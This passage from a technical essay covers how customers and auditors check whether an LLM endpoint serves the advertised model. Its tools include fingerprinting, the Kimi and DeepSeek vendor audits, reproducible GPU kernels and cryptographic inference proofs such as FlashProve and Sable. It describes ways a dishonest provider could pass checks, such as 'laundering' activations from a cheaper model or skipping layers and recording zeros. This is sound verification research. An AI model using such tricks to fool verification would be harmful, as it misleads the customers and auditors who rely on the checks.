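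$$\frac{P(\text{swap}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{stack}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{0.80}{0.02}=4$$

If the identifier doesn't flag the endpoint, the probability of a swap falls to 2%.

These figures assume that every alarm has one of only two causes. They also assume that the identifier's error rates hold for stack changes large enough to set off the detector, which may be the ones most likely to mislead it. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, and nobody has measured the real one, because providers confirm so few changes. The result depends heavily on these numbers:

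| Changed assumption | Probability of a swap after a flag |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 100 stack changes for every swap | 29% |
| Identifier flags 10% of stack changes | 44% |
| Identifier flags 60% of stack changes | 12% |
| 300 further alarms come from new system prompts, and the identifier flags 20% of them | 50% |

A badly chosen identifier can raise false alarms on honest endpoints. In one of Fang and colleagues' tests, LLMmap misidentified three of five honest endpoints.

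A second flag from an independent identifier with the same error rates would raise the probability from 80% to 99.4%. A second flag from the same identifier would not, because a hidden prompt that caused one false flag would probably cause another.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, Claude users began reporting worse replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem entirely to three overlapping infrastructure bugs.

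On August 5, Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

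The remaining bug came from new sampling code that Anthropic deployed in late August to fix a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The engineers removed an older workaround, which had been hiding a compiler fault that affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes dropped the most likely one, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

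Customers could see from the text alone that something was wrong, and a Thai word in an English reply suggested a fault in token generation. Using Amazon Bedrock as a control would have narrowed the search further, because the routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there and the other two bugs had no effect. Worse replies on Anthropic's API than on Bedrock would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers. A model identifier would have added little, since the replies still came from Claude.

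Repeating the test could have misled an auditor. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a batch of 200 independently routed requests would include no misrouted ones 20% of the time. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a customer whose first request reached the wrong server was likely to stay on it. One auditor could have found a severe fault in every session from one account while another found nothing.

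Only Anthropic could identify the bugs, and it took weeks even with full access. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The sampling bug could also appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. The engineers never reproduced this bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, so Anthropic's own account leaves part of the cause uncertain. On September 12, Anthropic told customers in a status page report, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. The technical explanation followed within five days.

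### Kimi K2 at other providers

Moonshot AI received complaints about tool calling when other companies hosted its open-weight Kimi K2 model. It responded with a public test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API.

The main score measures whether the two services call a tool on the same requests. Let $P$ be the share of the provider's tool calls that the official API also made, and $R$ the share of the official API's calls that the provider also made. The score is

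$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If each service makes 1,000 tool calls and 840 of them are on the same requests, the score is 84%. A second score is the share of calls that follow the required format.

Moonshot set the passing score by testing its own API repeatedly. For K2-0905, these runs averaged 84% and the lowest was 82.71%, so it accepts anything above 80%. The margin covers random sampling on Moonshot's own equipment, with a little to spare for other stacks. These are some of the results from November 15, 2025:

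| Service | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | 84% on average | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM engine | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang engine | At least 80% | 73.1% |
| Baseten | At least 80% | 72.5% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Baseten and Together made formatting errors about as often as the two open-source engines, so they were probably running similar software without extra controls on format. Their scores give no reason to suspect altered weights. Groq showed the opposite pattern, with no formatting errors but different decisions about when to call a tool.

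For a newer model, K2 Thinking, Chutes called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official API. Its score of 68.1% implies that it called a tool on about 98% of the requests where the official API did, and on roughly 1,700 others. Calling tools this often, whatever the request, suggests that the cause is a template or a setting more than rounding, though the outputs don't show which.

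vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer investigated a difference between two deployments of K2-0905. The model made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. To test the template, the engineer built the full prompt separately and sent it to a lower-level interface that bypassed vLLM's own formatting. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and engine had not changed, so the formatting must have caused those failures.

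vLLM had been leaving out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. It also changed empty messages into a form that the template couldn't handle, and it rejected valid tool calls whose identifiers departed slightly from Kimi's format. After Kimi's team corrected the template, the agreement score rose to 83.57%, about the same as the official API's score against itself. The number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

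Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens that the model can choose. The API also corrects old tool identifiers before the model receives them. A provider without these two steps could run the right weights correctly and still differ from the official service. The engineer learned about the steps from Kimi's team. A customer with only the outputs would have seen missing and invalid tool calls, and could easily have blamed quantization.

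Moonshot's later Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with K2.6, uses several tests to try to separate such causes. After checking the settings, it runs a five-minute test of reading text in images to look for faults in image processing. Long mathematics problems expose quantization damage and key-value cache errors that short tests miss. The verifier keeps the tool-calling test and uses a coding test to cover longer tasks. Moonshot needed about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers to run the full set, so it suits an investigation better than hourly monitoring.

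### Three resellers of closed models

Moonshot could compare providers with its own service and help repair them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited resellers that were much less open. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, without disclosing where the replies come from. The researchers found 17 of them in the code or methods of 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from each of three of these services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

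LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) to the wrong model. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version. Model Equality Testing found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

Some of the 11 mismatches are weaker evidence of substitution than others. In seven, LLMmap identified a different model from the same developer. In two of these seven, it reported a larger and more expensive model than the customer had paid for (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A reseller would have little reason to substitute a more expensive model, so an identification error is a plausible explanation.

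The four mismatches across developers are more serious, but two of them conflict with other evidence. LLMmap identified two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. These endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, solved 3.3% of them. A model of this size is very unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 on hard mathematics, even though Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can resemble the claimed model on standard tests. The endpoints may have served a stronger model that was missing from LLMmap's list, or GPT-5 with a hidden prompt.

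The evidence of substitution is stronger for a GPT-4o-mini endpoint that LLMmap identified as Qwen2.5-7B. The endpoint's mathematics score fell sharply, as it would if Qwen2.5-7B had replaced GPT-4o-mini, and Model Equality Testing also found a difference on both science and mathematics questions.

A fingerprint can identify a model correctly even when the model is performing badly. LLMmap recognized Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% from Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced or disabled the model's reasoning to save money. Each reseller's answers matched Google's on almost exactly the same share of questions, about 49.6%, which suggests a common cause. The resellers might share a supplier, for example, or use software that drops the same setting when it forwards a request.

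To check the two methods, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three with substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. If there were ten stack changes for every swap, a flag from LLMmap would mean a 76% probability of a swap. That figure is probably too high for the resellers, because the researchers modelled the substitutes on mismatches LLMmap had already reported and included no hidden prompts or unfamiliar stacks in the honest endpoints.

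The outputs showed that many of the endpoints did not reproduce the official service, which is enough to make them unsuitable for research on a named model, but did not show what the resellers were running. The researchers did not contact the resellers, because that might have changed the resellers' behavior, and they call a mismatch a "deceptive model claim" without asserting intent. They recommend avoiding any endpoint that fails LLMmap, Model Equality Testing, a check for unstable results or a check of the company's legal registration. This rule is reasonable for choosing a service but not for diagnosing one. At the error rates in their experiment, the first two tests alone would reject about 7.5% of honest endpoints if their errors were independent.

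### Six third-party routes to DeepSeek V4 Flash

In August 2026, researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab audited services that sold the July 31 release of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, used 12 prompts that ask the model to choose a digit, sometimes with stated odds. They sent each prompt 50 times to every service and compared the answers with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own API. Their score is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

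$$D=\sum_i\theta_i\ln\frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the endpoint's probability of answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the reference's. They subtract the amount that random sampling alone would produce and average the result over the prompts. If a reference chooses evenly between two digits and an endpoint chooses them 75% and 25% of the time, the divergence is 0.13.

| Service | Average divergence | Tasks completed on Terminal-Bench |
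|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.001 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra (declared FP8) | 0.119 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 37.1% |
| Ark | 0.159 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 58.4% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 50.6% |

As a control, the researchers tested DeepSeek's API against itself. It passed, which makes a fault in the test software unlikely. All six other services failed. Four more batches from DigitalOcean scored between 0.12 and 0.15, so the difference there persisted.

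A change of GPU alone is unlikely to explain scores this large. For an evenly balanced choice, the median shift between GPUs that Cooper and colleagues found would produce a divergence of about 0.0005, less than 1/200 of the smallest failing score. Differences in sampling settings, templates, reasoning modes or precision are more likely causes. Wu and colleagues requested the same temperature everywhere, but their saved data don't include the top-p setting. The provider may also be serving an older checkpoint. According to DeepSeek's changelog, the July 31 release has the same architecture and size as the preview version but new post-training, so a provider that had not updated would be serving a model closely related to the right one.

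The researchers state that text alone cannot show which component changed or whether the change was deliberate. They did not compare the services with local copies at several precisions, and the one provider that declared 8-bit weights had the smallest divergence of the six. Divergence was also a poor predictor of usefulness. Aliyun had the highest divergence but completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%.

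DigitalOcean did worst on Terminal-Bench, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so slow service may account for much of the gap. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, reports a separate comparison using OpenRouter's 32-day average scores for the same model as of September 7. DigitalOcean also did poorly there, scoring 75.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 58.4% on a tool-calling test, compared with 90.2% and 81.3% for DeepSeek's own service.

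DigitalOcean's GPQA score was about the same in both comparisons, while DeepSeek's was much higher in OpenRouter's. One explanation is that OpenRouter's tests let the model reason at length, but DigitalOcean limited its reasoning. Parikh had already found that services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash differed in whether they used reasoning. A customer could look for such a limit by comparing the reasoning token counts that the two services report, but would need DigitalOcean's settings to confirm it.

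## Reproducible inference and cryptographic proof

Engineers can reduce rounding differences between servers by fixing the order in which a GPU adds numbers or by calculating with more digits. A provider can also send evidence of how it produced a reply.

### Repeating a reply on the same type of GPU

In 2025, Thinking Machines published batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The vLLM and SGLang engines later adopted kernels of this kind.

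Estimates of the slowdown vary. Cooper and colleagues cite about 20% for matrix multiplication. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, 63% fewer than the 527 trillion reached by Nvidia's standard library. The kernel did not use some features of newer GPUs that Nvidia's library uses, so better engineering could probably close part of the gap.

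The slowdown affects every request in the batch. In one test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests at once generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid this. The server generates tokens with its usual fast kernels, then replays a recent stretch of the reply in a single pass of fixed size. Because every replay has the same shape, its additions always happen in the same order. If the replay gives the same tokens, the server sends them to the user. If, for example, the tenth token differs, the server keeps the first nine and resumes from there.

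Like Token-DiFR's check, the replay takes much less computing time than generating the text. More than half of requests needed no correction. Only requests that need reproducible output are replayed, and Gond and colleagues report nearly normal speed when there are few of them.

Both remedies work on one type of GPU at a time. A model run on an A100 and on an H100 can give the same replies every time on each GPU, but the replies can still differ between the two.

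### Agreement between different GPUs

Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce differences between GPUs with LayerCast, which stores most weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. According to Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast reduces the share of problems with divergent replies to below 3.4% and uses 34% less memory than storing everything in FP32.

LayerCast is slow because the GPU writes a temporary FP32 copy of each weight matrix to memory and reads it back. Reading weights takes much of the decode time, and FP32 weights take twice as long to read as BF16 ones. LayerCast makes flipped tokens rare but still possible, because Nvidia's library still adds numbers in a different order on different GPUs.

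In September 2026, Cooper and colleagues introduced ReproFuse, which also fixes the order of addition. That order depends only on the shape of the matrices. ReproFuse splits long sums at fixed points, adds the parts in a fixed sequence and never searches for the fastest kernel on a particular machine. Its kernels read the BF16 weights and convert them to FP32 inside the processor, so they never write the FP32 copy to memory.

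ReproFuse also avoids tensor cores, whose internal arithmetic Nvidia does not document and changes between generations. It uses the GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instruction because the IEEE 754 standard specifies that instruction's result to the last bit. Choosing FP32 in the software isn't enough to avoid tensor cores, because modern Nvidia GPUs typically run FP32 matrix multiplications on them in a format called TF32, which keeps only ten mantissa bits.

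ReproFuse gave bit-identical results on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for the seven matrix multiplications on which the standard library's results had differed between GPUs. A request's results also stayed the same at every batch size tested, up to 64. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but that comparison does not show how much slower it is than ordinary BF16 serving, which uses the much faster tensor cores. The slowdown is probably largest in prefill, which depends most on fast arithmetic.

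The guarantee covers only a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. Attention, normalization and sampling still use the engine's own code, which could behave differently on different GPUs. Each experiment ran on a single GPU, so the results don't cover large models split across several.

| Remedy | Same result under varying load? | Same result on different GPUs? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
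| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | No | Matrix multiplication 20% to 63% slower |
| LLM-42 | Yes | No | Grows with the share of requests that need it |
| LayerCast | Usually | Usually | FP32 arithmetic and twice the weight traffic |
| ReproFuse | In linear layers, up to 64 requests | In linear layers, on three Nvidia GPUs | FP32 arithmetic, but faster than LayerCast |

### From a statistical test to an equality check

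If an auditor could reproduce an endpoint's calculations bit for bit, any difference in a greedy reply, or in a sampled reply with a known seed, would show that something had changed. The auditor would no longer need a threshold or a set of honest configurations.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Token-DiFR had to distinguish a mismatch rate of about 8% with 4-bit weights from an honest rate of about 1%. With a bit-exact reference, the honest rate would be zero and one mismatch would be enough. If a change affects a fraction $p$ of tokens independently, the chance of seeing at least one mismatch in $n$ tokens is

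$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p=0.08$, 36 tokens give a 95% chance of detection. A fault that changes only one token in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tokens to detect with the same probability. Exact logprobs would reveal most such faults much sooner, because logprobs can change even when the chosen token does not.

An equality check still can't distinguish a kernel update from altered weights, so the provider would have to publish the exact software versions, precision, template and sampling method, and announce every change to them.

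Few commercial services could offer this today. Many run private engines whose kernels an auditor can't copy, and some use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to co-founder Tom Brown in a company video transcribed by Simon Willison. Each chip type needs its own software stack. ReproFuse has shown agreement only among Nvidia GPUs, and a provider would have to give up some speed to use it.

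A provider with mixed hardware could still make each stack reproducible separately. An auditor would then keep one exact reference per stack and accept any reply that fully matches one of them. Emulation could reduce the need to own every chip. Cankaya's program already reproduces the matrix arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs, and Cooper and colleagues describe Hawkeye, a similar system that emulates tensor cores on a CPU. They report it is about ten times slower, which would limit it to occasional checks.

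### Evidence from inside the model

A provider can make checking easier by sending some of the model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token. These contain much more information than the text, but they are large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final layer produces 4,096 two-byte values per token, or about 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens.

TOPLOC compresses this evidence by about a factor of 1,000. It encodes the largest values from the final layer in 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). The auditor runs the prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass and checks whether the copy's values are close to the encoded ones. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, including when the provider and auditor used different types of GPU.

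Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR uses random projections instead. The provider multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix $R$ that the auditor also knows, which turns thousands of values into a much shorter list. If the provider's vector is $h$ and the auditor's is $h'$, the auditor measures

$$\lVert Rh-Rh'\rVert$$

A random projection roughly preserves distances, so a large distance between two projected vectors means the original vectors were far apart. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens, compared with about 300 for Token-DiFR. It also required sending 25% to 75% less data than earlier activation methods.

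Both methods still need a tolerance, which the auditor has to set from honest runs on all the stacks it accepts, as with Token-DiFR.

Activations also show less about how the provider chose the tokens, because for a given text they are the same whatever the temperature. A dishonest provider could even generate a reply with a cheaper model, run the finished text once through the advertised model, and send the genuine activations from that run. Song calls this "laundering". To detect it, the auditor also has to check whether the advertised model would plausibly have chosen those tokens, for example with Token-DiFR.

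### Proving a reply with FlashProve

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR require the auditor to hold the weights, so most customers of closed models cannot use them. A cryptographic proof can remove this requirement. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights.

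First, the provider publishes a *commitment*, a short piece of data computed from the weights. The provider can't later switch to different weights that fit the same commitment, and nobody can recover the weights from it. Next, the provider generates a reply and a proof that a model with the committed weights produced it. Finally, the customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

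Checking can take far less work than repeating the calculation. A simple example is a test of matrix multiplication. Suppose a provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The customer picks a random vector, such as (1, 2), and multiplies it by the claimed answer, which gives (63, 143). Multiplying the vector by the second matrix and then by the first also gives (63, 143), so the answer passes. If the provider had written 20 instead of 19, the first result would have been (64, 143). For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check needs over 1,000 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Proof systems such as FlashProve use the sumcheck protocol, a more elaborate technique that also works when the customer can't see the matrices.

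This kind of check needs exact arithmetic. With BF16 numbers, the two results could differ slightly even if the provider is honest. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so the results no longer differ between GPUs.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these costs:

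| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commitment | About 39 minutes, once per model; covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Proof | About 110 tokens per second on one H100; 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Verification | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving in FP8 |

The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. The proofs do not cover the prover program, which people have to audit in the usual way.

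FlashProve proves less than a customer might expect. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that by default each proof covers a single token, the greedy choice after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token in a reply, but by a looser rule than greedy choice. Neither mode checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as complete.

Solberg's system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the sampling and the stopping point. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, cost 6.4 cents and produced a 134.8 MiB proof. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, depending on the length and number of sequences. About 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

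The integer version of a model sometimes chooses different tokens from the original. FlashProve's greedy choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Sable's differed at 13.7%, although its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the BF16 originals on MMLU. Because 4-bit weights change a similar share of tokens, an auditor who compared an endpoint serving the integer version with a BF16 copy could flag it for quantization, even though the provider had proved exactly what it was running.

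### Checking ordinary arithmetic

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Liang Song, lets a provider keep the BF16 or 8-bit arithmetic it already uses. The provider commits to a record of the calculation, then proves a few steps selected by random challenges. Each step only has to be correct to within a numerical tolerance.

Song shows why a fixed percentage won't work as the tolerance. If a calculation adds 100 and −99.9, the answer is 0.1. A rounding error of 0.1% in the first number is as large as the answer itself. The tolerance for each output $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$ therefore has to grow with the size of the terms:

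$$\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,|x_j|$$

A check's sensitivity also depends on where it takes place. A layer contains several successive matrix multiplications, and each can magnify errors from the one before. A check on only the values passing between layers must allow for the worst combination of these errors, which can be tens of times larger than the actual error. Small but systematic changes can stay within that allowance and pass the check.

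Song measured this with Qwen3-0.6B on six prompts, generating 48 tokens for each. The table shows the share of the model's computation that fell outside the tolerance.

| Change | Checked at each matrix multiplication | Checked at layer boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B served instead | 82.4% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 68.1% | 75.9% |
| 8-bit weights, otherwise unchanged | 68.1% | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 68.1% | 38.3% |
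| Attention limited to a 16-token window | 7.8% | 0% |
| Alternate layers skipped and replaced with zeros | 0.01% | 38.0% |

The finer check caught all of the quantized multiplications, which account for 68.1% of the model's computation. Ten random samples, chosen in proportion to computation, would therefore miss the 8-bit weights about once in 90,000 audits. Ten samples at layer boundaries would miss them 71% of the time. These figures come from a simulation on a very small model. Song rounded the weights to 8-bit values and converted them back, without using a GPU's real 8-bit arithmetic, so the percentages may differ for a commercial service.

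Under the finer check, a provider that skips a layer and records zeros will still pass nearly every individual check, because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. Song addresses this by counting a step as bad if any of the nearby steps that feed into it are bad, which catches the trick but makes the proof require more computation.

Honest providers can also fail the check if their settings are unsuitable. With suitable settings, none of 392,928 honest calculations on two small models fell outside the tolerance. But PyTorch, a widely used software library, allows some partial sums in BF16 by default. With that default, 2,268 of 3,024 prefill results from two types of multiplication in Qwen3-0.6B failed, by up to 31 times the tolerance. A provider could change its settings to comply, and doing so reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7% in Song's tests. Widening the tolerance to accept the default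 setting would make real changes harder to detect.

In a later version of the system, proving a reply took about 570 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds to generate it. Song suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove only about 1% of them, chosen at random. The default guarantee only limits bad computation to less than half of the total computation and bad tokens to less than half of the reply. Stricter limits would require more samples.

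### Where outputs are still the only evidence

These methods require the provider to record activations, run a proof system or serve the model in a published, reproducible way, so they are no longer black-box tests. Another option is trusted hardware, in which the chip certifies the software it runs, but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song cites throughput losses from trusted hardware of 2.9% for an H100 handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% for one handling a single request.

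A proof also can't show that the committed weights are those of the advertised model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can compute Sable's commitment from the public weights and compare it with the provider's. Customers of a closed model have to rely on the developer's statement that a commitment belongs to a particular model. Even so, an outside evaluator could record the commitment during testing, and customers could later check that they were getting the same weights.

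A reseller could pass on the developer's proof with each reply, but a reseller that substitutes cheaper models has an incentive not to. Its customers still have to identify the model from the text of the replies. So do customers of closed models whose developers publish no proofs, and researchers checking replies collected before proofs were available.

An auditor can compare the endpoint's greedy replies with those of a trusted copy if the model's weights are public, even if the provider refuses to help. If the weights are closed and the suspect endpoint is the developer's official API, nobody outside the company has an independent reference.
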